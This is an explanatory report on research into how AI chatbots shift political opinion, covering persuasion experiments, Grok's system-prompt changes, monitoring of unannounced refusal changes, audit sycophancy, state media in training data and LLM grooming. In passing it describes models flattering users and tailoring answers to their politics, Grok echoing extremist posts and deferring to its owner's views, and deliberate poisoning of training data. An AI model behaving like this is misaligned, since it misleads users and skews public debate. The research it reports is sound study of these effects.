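| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
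| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The ordinary summaries therefore moved readers about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. A difference of 0.10 on this scale equals 2.5 points out of 100, roughly a quarter of the shift chatbots produced when Hackenburg and colleagues told them to argue.

The result for the ordinary summaries is less certain than the result for the liberal ones. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the liberal summaries had a clear effect in all three groups, but the ordinary summaries had no significant effect in any of them. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, though a further analysis found moderate support for the ordinary summaries having no effect within these groups.

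GPT-4o's accounts left readers more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but Wikipedia is also not a neutral baseline, so the gap doesn't show which account was fairer. Both events were protests by the left, although the researchers found that GPT-4o also tended to give liberal accounts of other events, including anti-union protests and riots against Black Americans.

*AI's hidden bias*, an AlphaGalileo press release on the study, describes the effects as modest but able to compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. This experiment did not test repeated use, and neither did the experiments with chatbots that argued for a side.

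### Reddit after the release of ChatGPT

In these experiments, people read or wrote alone. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied people arguing with one another on r/politics, the largest political forum on the discussion site Reddit. They compared comments from the three months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with those from the three months after. They subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier to remove seasonal patterns. The data covered almost 6.9 million posts and comments.

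The researchers scored each comment's slant on a scale from −1 to 1, using phrases that each party favoured in Congress in 2021, such as "gun violence" on the left and "gas prices" on the right. After the release, comments by left-leaning users moved 0.003 to the left, and comments by right-leaning users moved about as far to the right. Most comments score very close to zero, so even this shift would take a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Hostility and toxic language decreased slightly on both sides.

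Reddit does not label comments that people wrote with AI, so Wang and colleagues inferred AI use from four signs: a comment's length, its use of passive verbs, how easily an older language model could predict its words, and its score from an OpenAI detector. For part of the analysis, they classed a comment as AI-assisted if the detector rated it among the 30% least human.

These comments tended to agree with whatever they replied to. The researchers link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to affirm what a user says. People in political forums mostly reply to their own side, so more agreement moved left-wing discussions further left and right-wing discussions further right. The same tendency made replies to opponents more moderate, but this effect was weaker. Language models also usually write politely, which would explain why hostility fell as the two sides moved apart. Hostility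 fell even in comments that the detector rated as human, perhaps because people adapted to a politer forum.

Some of the evidence fits this account well. The shift in slant was much larger among less active users. Their comments also became longer and more predictable after the release, as one would expect if they had started using ChatGPT.

The detector is the weakest part of the study. On average, it gave comments a 28.6% probability of being human, although three of the four periods in the data came before ChatGPT existed. It must have misjudged many human comments, which averaged 34 words. Wang and colleagues argue that random errors cancel out across millions of comments, and they got similar results with other cutoffs. But the errors may not be random, because a comment full of familiar party phrases might look machine-written and also score as more partisan, whoever wrote it.

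Politics could also explain some of the change. The midterm elections took place three weeks before ChatGPT's release. The researchers repeated the analysis with false release dates three weeks, six months and a year earlier, and found no similar divergence. This makes the midterms and longer trends less likely explanations, but it cannot rule out events after the release, such as the criminal referral of Trump in December 2022. The most active users, whose writing showed little sign of AI, also began posting about 50% more comments a month, which suggests that something besides ChatGPT was drawing people to the forum. Hostility may have fallen because the campaign was over, and the researchers describe their tests with false dates only for slant.

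Even if ChatGPT caused the whole change, the change was in what people posted. Wang and colleagues stress that this does not show that anyone's beliefs changed.

### Evidence that chatbots moderate opinion

The Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch was more optimistic in an article of 28 March 2026, which Language Log quotes in *AI ↔ Social Media?* He suspected that chatbots, like radio and television, favour elites and experts. He contrasted these with media like the printing press and TikTok, which he said let more people publish and amplify radical voices.

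To test this, Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of answers about policy and society from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, according to MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?*. The main finding was that every chatbot nudged people away from the most extreme positions, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. Grok nudged them towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left, the news site Hvylya reports.

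UnHerd (2026) called the analysis questionable at best by the standards of social science. Comparing chatbots with existing survey answers can show which way the chatbots lean relative to the public, but not whether, or how far, real users' views would shift after a conversation.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, measured people's opinions before and after a conversation with a chatbot. They also asked whether any change was good, which is hard to judge when people disagree about politics. Their standard was the deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a fair way to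 change someone's mind.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four such polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, climate, voting and chatbots themselves. They then had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models, none of which was told to persuade. Three-quarters discussed one of these subjects and the rest discussed travel.

After discussing the American political issues, 44% of participants said that the conversation had changed their views. The changes were modest compared with those in experiments where researchers told models to persuade. Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction after the conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. This pattern did not appear among people who had discussed travel.

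But the deliberative polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the conversations with chatbots left it practically unchanged. The overall spread of opinion grew slightly after those conversations, though not clearly more than in the group that discussed travel. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, since a chatbot may tell people what they want to hear more often than a political opponent would, but they did not test this.

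Using a chatbot may affect people's opinions more when they also discuss the issue with each other. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants thought an issue through with an AI system before discussing it in a group. The AI led more of them to reconsider their opinions before the discussion, but it did not change the overall direction in which opinions had moved by the end. Opinions converged in all the groups during the discussion, and most in those that had prepared with the AI.

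These findings conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they measure different things. Burn-Murdoch's analysis examines which way chatbots push users, the Reddit study examines what people post, and DeliberationBench examines what people think. A chatbot can give moderate answers to someone who mainly remembers the parts they like. It may also be less moderate when given something to agree with, such as a partisan post or, as in the Princeton audit before the midterms, a memory of the user's earlier conversations.

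The studies conflict on whether chatbots make the public less divided. DeliberationBench found no sign that they do, and it deserves more weight because it assigned people at random and measured their opinions.

### How moderation can move the whole public

Even if chatbots did make everyone more moderate, they could still shift the public in one direction. Suppose that opinions run from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right) and average 50. A chatbot moves each user a tenth of the way towards 45, a position slightly left of centre. Someone at 10 moves right to 13.5, and someone at 90 moves left to 85.5. Both are now less extreme, and the public is less divided. But the average has fallen to 49.5. In general,

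change in the average = strength of the pull × (point the chatbot pulls towards − current average).

The people who started at 10 and 90 have moved furthest, but they have not changed sides. Only the people who started between 50 and about 50.6 have done so, moving just half a point to end slightly left of the midpoint. They would be unlikely to notice, and a journalist looking for radicalised users would find none, but these people could still decide a close election.

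Deliberative polls also move average opinion, so the direction of a shift alone cannot show whether better information or a slant caused it. Hewitt and colleagues therefore compare the shift with the effect of deliberation. This standard has limits too, because someone has to choose what goes into the briefing material.

The total effect also depends on which chatbots people use. If 80% of the public used one that pulled users towards 45 and the other 20% used one that pulled them towards 55, the effects would partly cancel out, and the average would fall by 0.3 points instead of 0.5. DeliberationBench found no significant overall differences between its six models, in which case less would cancel out. If the company behind the more popular chatbot moved its target from 45 to 55, the average would rise by half a point, though every user's chatbot would still sound moderate.

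## When a company changes what its chatbot says about politics

Elon Musk's company xAI has changed how its chatbot, Grok, answers political questions several times, and the changes haven't always made its answers more moderate. Grok replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network X, so outsiders can see much more of what it writes than they can with ChatGPT or Claude. This makes the changes unusually easy to notice and well documented.

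### Grok in 2025

In February 2025, X users discovered that someone had altered Grok so it would not name Musk when people asked who spread misinformation, PolitiFact reports. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed Grok's instructions without asking anyone.

The next change, on 14 May, was far more conspicuous. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service. Musk has promoted similar claims, and the South African government strongly denies that any genocide is taking place. Users noticed the same day. Newsday (2025) reports that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. A chatbot's replies usually vary, but these kept making nearly identical points. Golbeck concluded that someone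 had written the answer into Grok's instructions and mistakenly made it appear much too often.

The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt at about 3:15 on the morning the replies appeared. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where developers share code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, users would have had much less reason to suspect it.

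In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing violence in the United States tends to be more deadly. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added public instructions telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) reported that by 8 July users were complaining that Grok had tilted to the right. One reply had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Because the new instructions were public, people could connect them with the new replies within days.

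Also on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said an update at about 11 p.m. the night before had restored old instructions. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. Staff experimented with the instructions and blamed three, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, which they said made it echo extremist threads.

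Another line xAI blamed, about not being afraid to offend politically correct people, was missing from the prompts it had published. The software developer Simon Willison pointed this out in a post about another version of Grok (*Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*). xAI was updating its public record by hand, and the record was incomplete two months after its promise. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, asked the company what checks it had introduced after May.

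Grok 4, which xAI released that month, also showed that a chatbot can favour its owner without being told to. When users asked "What do you think?", the model sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject and aligned its answer with that, according to a company statement quoted in Willison (2025). xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis.

### How far Grok moved

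The New York Times tested how these changes affected Grok's answers to 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains that the reporters recreated earlier versions by giving Grok the system prompts xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about the government or the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

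A system prompt is therefore a quick but imprecise way to change a chatbot's politics. It can work well on a single question. After Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, WUSF (2025) reports. xAI sells businesses a version of Grok without these instructions, and that version's answers to the 41 questions were much more neutral. This difference is good evidence that the prompt, more than the training, caused the slant in the public version.

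One test question asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from May, Grok declined to choose. With the prompt from 6 July, it said that data associated the left with more violent incidents. This is consistent with Grok's earlier statement that right-wing violence is more deadly, because one claim is about the number of incidents and the other is about deaths. A company can reverse the impression an answer gives by changing which measure its chatbot cites.

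Noticing such a change can take expertise. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that the climate scientist Andrew Dessler recognised Grok was repeating familiar arguments of climate change deniers, which earlier versions had not done. When a reporter asked about the shift, Grok's answer was that xAI had tried to make it politically neutral. That may be right, but a chatbot is an unreliable source of information about its own training.

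Measurements of Grok's political slant from 2026 differ. When it had to give Convovo a single name, it nearly always chose Republicans. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through 20 role-played scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven models averaged between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, which was not statistically distinguishable from the centre because its scores varied nearly four times as much as those of most other models. Its slant seems to depend heavily on the question and on whether it has to choose a side.

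A chatbot's political answers also depend on the user. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. The simulated users differed only in their politics, which they revealed in small talk before asking about a subject such as abortion and pressing twice for a direct answer. Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberals and conservatives. The newer Grok 4.3 still did so for conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Timoneda considers the newer version significantly more conservative for this reason, but reports that its average position stayed about the same, so a single bias score would not have shown the change.

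Grok's slant may also reach people who use other chatbots. xAI's language model writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia launched in October 2025. AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026). Early studies found its articles further to the right than Wikipedia's. For example, both report that Ohio's governor signed an abortion ban, but Grokipedia first introduces him as a longstanding "pro-life advocate".

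### Changes that companies did not announce

Most chatbots don't reply in public, and few changes are as strange as Grok's in May 2025. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that looks for quieter changes by repeating the same requests. It covers 421 topics, most of them from Pew's list of research subjects. For each topic, it asks a model to repeat the text of up to ten Wikipedia pages, chosen by the researchers and kept in fixed wording, and records whether the model refuses. Wikipedia's tone is neutral, so a refusal suggests that the subject itself may have triggered a restriction. The system tested OpenAI's content filter weekly and the language models every two weeks, because each round of language model tests took about ten days.

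It confirmed one change that OpenAI had announced, that GPT-5 refused less often than its predecessor GPT-4.1 (1.2% of pages compared with 3.9%). It also found two changes that OpenAI had not announced. In one, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025, during ceasefire negotiations over Gaza. There were at most ten pages on the topic, so the rise represents no more than four additional refusals. Neither GPT-5 nor the content filter showed a similar rise.

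In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%. That week, Texas legislators were passing a bill to let people sue distributors of abortion medication. The rise came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and GPT-5's replies cited dangerous procedural details and dosages. Metaxa and Engler report that the rate was back to normal a week later. By then, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on abortion had risen to 30%.

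Because a model can refuse by chance, Dai and colleagues sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times, but never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker", so the refusals on abortion were not flukes. GPT-4.1 also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, which it had never refused in the regular rounds. When each page is tested only once per round, chance alone can make a refusal rate appear to rise or fall. The reruns did not cover GPT-5's two refusals or the pages about Israel.

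Even a real rise in refusals would not show what caused it. AI Watchman tracks 52 categories on several models, and there is always some controversy in the news, so a few jumps will coincide with related events by chance. A company could also restrict medical instructions for reasons unrelated to politics, and its model might then refuse a page about abortion pills. The models' stated reasons help little, because GPT-4.1 cited length in about 70% of its refusals even though it repeated hundreds of longer pages. Only OpenAI's own records could show what it changed and why.

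*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) reports three more unannounced changes, found using ordinary chat windows in the weeks before the 2026 midterms. Twice a day for 30 days, five chatbot configurations rated 40 actions by recent US presidents from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial). On five days in mid-September, Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral. At its highest effort setting, 14% of its ratings were zero, compared with 2.5% or less on other days. Anthropic's published system prompt did not change in that period, and the neutral shift ended on the day the company released the next version. Mistral's chatbot became permanently milder and less confident after an update that users saw mainly as a renamed option. On six days, another Claude model, Sonnet 5, gave a different cutoff date for its training data and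 wrote longer comments.

These changes did not reverse the overall ranking of the presidents. They mostly affected how strongly the chatbots judged, not which side they favoured. Vasilyev also cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues, who questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude weekly for 36 weeks and found a small drift to the right, often when a company released a new version. A user who asked about politics only now and then would have been unlikely to notice the drift.

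### The case for longitudinal monitoring

Vasilyev could find the changes only because the earlier answers had been saved. Metaxa, who also worked on AI Watchman, and Engler want researchers to ask AI systems the same questions at regular intervals and save the answers, a practice called longitudinal monitoring. They argue that language models are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded in larger products and personalised, so answers that nobody records at the time are lost. The same problems would hamper an investigation of Rivera's win.

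People can still test some old versions of a chatbot. Anyone who kept the files of an open-weight model can run it again, and the Times could recreate earlier versions of Grok because it had their system prompts. But neither method recovers what a particular user saw, because the answers could also depend on that user's stored history and that day's search results.

AI Watchman tracks change over time better than it tracks personalisation. It sends its requests through an API, without the memory a regular user would have built up. The Princeton audit before the midterms captured memory, but only for a small group over a few days. A fuller record would have to combine the two approaches across many languages and products, which Metaxa and Engler accept would be expensive. They do not expect companies to supply the data voluntarily, because social media companies gave researchers only intermittent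 access to theirs.

### What companies mean by neutral

Monitoring can show that a chatbot has changed, but people need a standard to decide whether the change was for the better. Anthropic tests Claude's even-handedness by asking it to argue opposite positions in paired requests. OpenAI tests ChatGPT's objectivity by grading its replies to about 500 questions worded with different political slants. Meta says it wants to remove bias from its Llama models and have them explain both sides of a contentious issue. Google restricted Gemini's answers about the 2024 elections in the United States and India, and later moved towards presenting both sides.

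Timoneda notes that the Anthropic and OpenAI tests use single questions and vary the wording, not the user. A company could therefore pass its own test and still treat users differently according to their politics. In the longer conversations about abortion, OpenAI's GPT adapted to the views of every kind of user. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no one else, but didn't adopt their views. Google's open-weight model Gemma declined to take a position with any user. All six systems agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so their restraint on politics looks like a policy rather than an inability to take sides.

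Metaxa and Engler also question whether neutrality is the right goal. They argue that misinformation is more common in right-wing political discourse in the United States, and cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left. Forcing such a model back to the centre could make it less accurate. But a company can present its own politics as the truth. xAI, which calls Grok "maximally truth-seeking", told it to distrust the mainstream media in the name of accuracy.

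Balance and accuracy conflict less when a question is clearly about facts or clearly about values. Five of the six systems in Timoneda's experiment gave every user the same answer on climate change, and few people would want a chatbot to compromise between opposing views on that question. Evidence alone cannot settle whether abortion should be legal, so a chatbot can present both sides with little loss of accuracy. Many political questions mix facts and values. All the chatbots in Vasilyev's experiment rated the Obama and Biden administrations positively on average and both Trump administrations negatively, although their instructions were to rely on evidence. Someone who expects balance would call those ratings slanted. Someone who expects accuracy would first ask whether they were right, but there was no agreed answer to check them against.

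### Pressure from the US government

Governments can also influence which standard a company adopts. In July 2025, the Trump administration announced that the federal government would buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral", as Dai and colleagues report. Unlike China's requirement that generated content reflect "core socialist values", a purchasing rule does not restrict what a company offers the public, so a company could sell the government a separate version, much as xAI does for businesses. But keeping two versions costs money, and a company that wants federal contracts may find it easier to change the model everyone uses.

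The two requirements can conflict in the same way that accuracy and even-handedness can. They also leave a government to judge whether answers are neutral, even when those answers concern its own record.

It is hard to tell whether this pressure has changed any chatbot. In February 2025, shortly after the change of president, OpenAI revised its policies to emphasise "intellectual freedom", but this was five months before the purchasing policy. Political pressure could explain the rightward drift that Nogueira and colleagues measured, but so could new training data or companies' own efforts to correct a left-wing slant. Comparing the versions that federal agencies use with the public ones would be more informative.

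### Whether audits measure the model or its guess about the auditor

Most audits find that language models lean left. Törnberg and Schimmel argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) that part of this lean may come from the models adapting to whoever seems to be asking. They gave six models three standard political questionnaires and varied only how the person asking described themselves. For 500 questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, they measured whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democratic or Republican voters. For a set of 30 questions, they also asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear.

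| Who was asking | Questions on which answers were closer to Democrats' | Times the model said the person wanted the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% | 75% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the unnamed person, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. They conclude that auditing a model without stating an identity is not neutral, because the models already respond as if the auditor expects a left-leaning answer.

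The experiment clearly shows that one score cannot describe how a model treats all its users. It is weaker evidence that the assumed auditor causes the left-wing lean. The answers barely moved when the person asking was a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American", so people who don't reveal their politics would probably get much the same lean. The answers shifted much more for the Republican, perhaps partly because they already leaned left and could shift further to the right. The models may also have treated "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably played some part, and do not claim that the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt.

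The type of question also matters. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) found that models that leaned left on a Swiss questionnaire about general principles took more centrist positions on real Swiss referendums. This may be because they rejected more proposals, from either side, once the questions involved concrete trade-offs.

These objections weaken claims about where a model stands politically more than claims that it has changed. If auditors send the same questions in the same way every month, what the model infers about them may well stay the same, so a sudden shift in its answers still means that something has changed. That could be the model's politics or the way it adapts to people, and auditors would need to vary the apparent user to tell which.

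## State-controlled media in the data that models learn from

A company has less control over its chatbot's training data than over the system prompt, which it can edit quickly. Some of the training data comes from governments. In many countries, the state owns newspapers, tells editors what to print and removes criticism from the internet. Software that collects web pages for training picks up what is left. ChatGPT and Claude may therefore have learned partly from text controlled by governments that have no authority over OpenAI or Anthropic.

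Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this in six studies, published in *Nature* in May 2026 as *State media control influences large language models*. Five concern China. They call news that a government has scripted or selected "state-coordinated media". Their collection contained about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

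### From Chinese newspapers to a model's answers

For the first study, the researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of training data from the web, for pages that shared long strings of words with these articles. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language pages. By the same method, only 0.13% matched Chinese Wikipedia. The share that matched these articles ranged from 3.3% to 24% among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, but was close to the overall rate among pages about football or the weather.

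Official Chinese is full of stock phrases, so two writers could produce similar passages independently. Two research assistants therefore compared pairs of texts to check for copying. Even among the least similar pairs that counted as matches, each assistant judged that at least 85% involved copying. Most pages matched only in part, and only 12% were on known government or news sites. Much of the official wording had evidently spread across the Chinese internet before anyone collected it.

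OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it in their models, which sometimes memorise text that is repeated often in the data. The researchers took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave five models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases with a near copy of the original ending, at least as often as they did for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. A model can also produce a predictable ending that wasn't in its training data, but the researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the others. Still, a model could memorise a slogan without expressing the opinion behind it in its other answers.

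To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained copies of Llama 2, a small open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar subjects and from the same years, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave all the copies the same post-training in English so that they could answer questions. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of a copy that had not been trained on the Chinese text.

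After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer about China's government almost 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese, where 50% would mean no difference. Unscripted state news and extra web pages also made the answers more favourable, but less often. The researchers then asked the original model, and copies trained on 64,000 documents of each kind, in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the copy trained on web pages answered that it is. The copy trained on unscripted state news described a hybrid system, and the copy trained on scripted news described a democracy.

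This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers controlled what a model learned, so it gives the most direct evidence of cause and effect. But the scripted news was among the last Chinese text that Llama 2 was trained on, and models tend to retain recent material better. Companies train commercial models on such news mixed with far more text from elsewhere. The researchers repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but that does not remove the difference.

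The effect was strongest in the simplified Chinese characters used in mainland China. It carried over most to the traditional characters used in Taiwan, followed by Japanese and Korean. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, they should describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

In the fourth study, the researchers put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that nobody could tell which language an answer came from, and nine assistants chose the more favourable one in each pair. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75% of the time when the subject was China and 53% of the time, which is close to chance, when it was another country. With an AI judge and a similar set of questions, the figure for China ranged from 69% for Claude 3 Sonnet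 to 88% for the larger Claude 3 Opus.

Chinese writers might think better of China than English-speaking writers do, whatever the state tells them. The Llama experiment is some evidence that this is not the whole explanation, because scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese text. Several models also favoured the governments of Russia and North Korea more in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Patriotism would not explain that, but China's state media might, because they often defend other authoritarian governments. Chinese writers could also have their own reasons for liking Russia.

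The models may also have adapted their answers to whoever seemed to be asking, as in Törnberg and Schimmel's audit, since a question in Chinese is a clue about the user. Comparing answers across languages cannot separate this from a direct effect of the training data. But if a model learned from state media what Chinese readers want to hear, the government has still influenced the answer.

The researchers had written those questions themselves, and real users might ask different ones. For the fifth study, they used 822 real prompts from WildChat, the collection of conversations that Zu also studied, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the prompts and questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

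In a sample of WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, about half of the users wanted writing that others might read, such as a school essay or work document, and 30% wanted an answer to a question.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media explains the results for China, similar results should appear wherever a government controls most of what people publish in a language. The sixth study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. This rule excluded languages such as Spanish and Arabic, in which many governments and independent outlets publish. The researchers asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in English and in the local language, and compared the answers with the countries' World Press Freedom Index scores.

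In countries where the press was less free, the models favoured the government more in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the models' answers were similar in both languages or slightly more critical in the local language.

Countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, such as tending to be poorer, and some of their languages have little text online. But Estonian and Lithuanian are also small languages, and their countries have some of the freest press, so a shortage of text alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. When the researchers asked about the United States and China in all these languages, the pattern mostly disappeared, which suggests that the models weren't just more positive about everything in certain languages. The original pattern held when the researchers used Spanish instead of English as the comparison, and for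 three of the four models when they used Chinese.

### Why the studies need one another

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive, because each one's results have other possible explanations, some of them harmless. They argue that the influence of state media is the only explanation that fits all six studies.

Together, the findings are persuasive because the researchers' explanation fits all of them, while each rival explanation fits only some. Stock phrases could account for many of the matches in CulturaX, but not for the change in Llama's answers. The artificial way the researchers trained Llama might have exaggerated that change, but it cannot account for the gap between languages in commercial models, which they did not train. National pride could produce that gap, and perhaps the pattern across countries, but it does not easily explain why scripted news changed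 Llama more than unscripted news on similar subjects.

State media therefore probably influence commercial models, but how much is unknown. The percentages show how often one answer was more favourable than another, not by how much. Only the companies could train a large commercial model with and without state media and see how much of the gap between languages disappeared.

### The same tests on newer models

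Waight and colleagues questioned the commercial models between November 2023 and early 2025, and developers had replaced most of them by the time the paper came out. For a companion website, the researchers used the models available in 2026 to repeat the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese with English, and the comparison between countries.

The results held. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers in the local language was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. All the newer models were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. They also completed far more of the state phrases than the older models had. But larger models memorise more text of every kind, so the increase doesn't show that state media make up a larger share of the training data.

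The replication found the same pattern in newer models despite two years of better training and safety work, which largely removes the objection that the findings apply only to old ones. But the replication did not include the real users' questions, and nobody has repeated the Llama experiment at the scale of a leading commercial model. The correlation is too strong to attribute to chance, but another difference between free and unfree countries could contribute to it.

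### Propaganda written for machines

Waight and colleagues think the influence they found has so far been unintentional. Nearly all the scripted articles date from before ChatGPT's release and were written for readers in China. They were still well suited to training because they were numerous, repeated the same wording, and were free to read. State-owned outlets often don't need to charge readers, but independent newspapers do, and some, including The New York Times, are suing AI companies for using their articles without payment. An AI company that takes whatever is freely available will therefore tend to collect more of the government's side.

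Other institutions can have a similar influence without propaganda. In a smaller test involving national vaccination schedules, the researchers found signs that public health agencies also shape what models tell people in their country's language.

Some false stories written to deceive people also reach chatbots. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, gives the example of Storm-1516, a Russian operation whose stories spread so widely that they appear in search results. A government can also publish material online specifically to influence the models that learn from it. Researchers call this LLM grooming, and the main suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites run by a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites copy and translate material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation,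 estimates that they publish at least 3.6 million articles a year.

Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), one of the English-language sites had an average of 955 visitors a month. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* notes that the sites have no search function, scroll badly and contain obvious mistranslations, which suggests that people are not the main audience. One statement of intent, though not from the network itself, comes from John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told a meeting there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

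Researchers disagree about whether the network has succeeded. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in a third of their answers, refuted them in 48% and gave no useful response in 18%. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots in Manchester and Bern in April 2025 and reached a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*.

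| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers that linked or referred to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8% |

The two teams' results differ much more on how often chatbots repeated the network's claims than on how often chatbots cited it, partly because the teams classified answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it urged caution about the claim, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. The prompts differed too. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated someone trying to produce misinformation, and some of these included instructions for getting past a chatbot's safeguards. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts. Their own test used only 13 prompts, and they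 describe it as preliminary.

The researchers attribute most of the citations to data voids, topics that reliable sources have barely covered. All 34 answers that referred to Pravda sites came from narrow prompts that closely matched the network's stories, and none came from prompts about widely debunked claims. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and six repeated the claim. There had been no ban, because the app had never been available in Ukraine. Voids like this can arise because newspapers rarely report that something has not happened. A chatbot that searched for the ban would find mainly the sites that had invented or copied the story.

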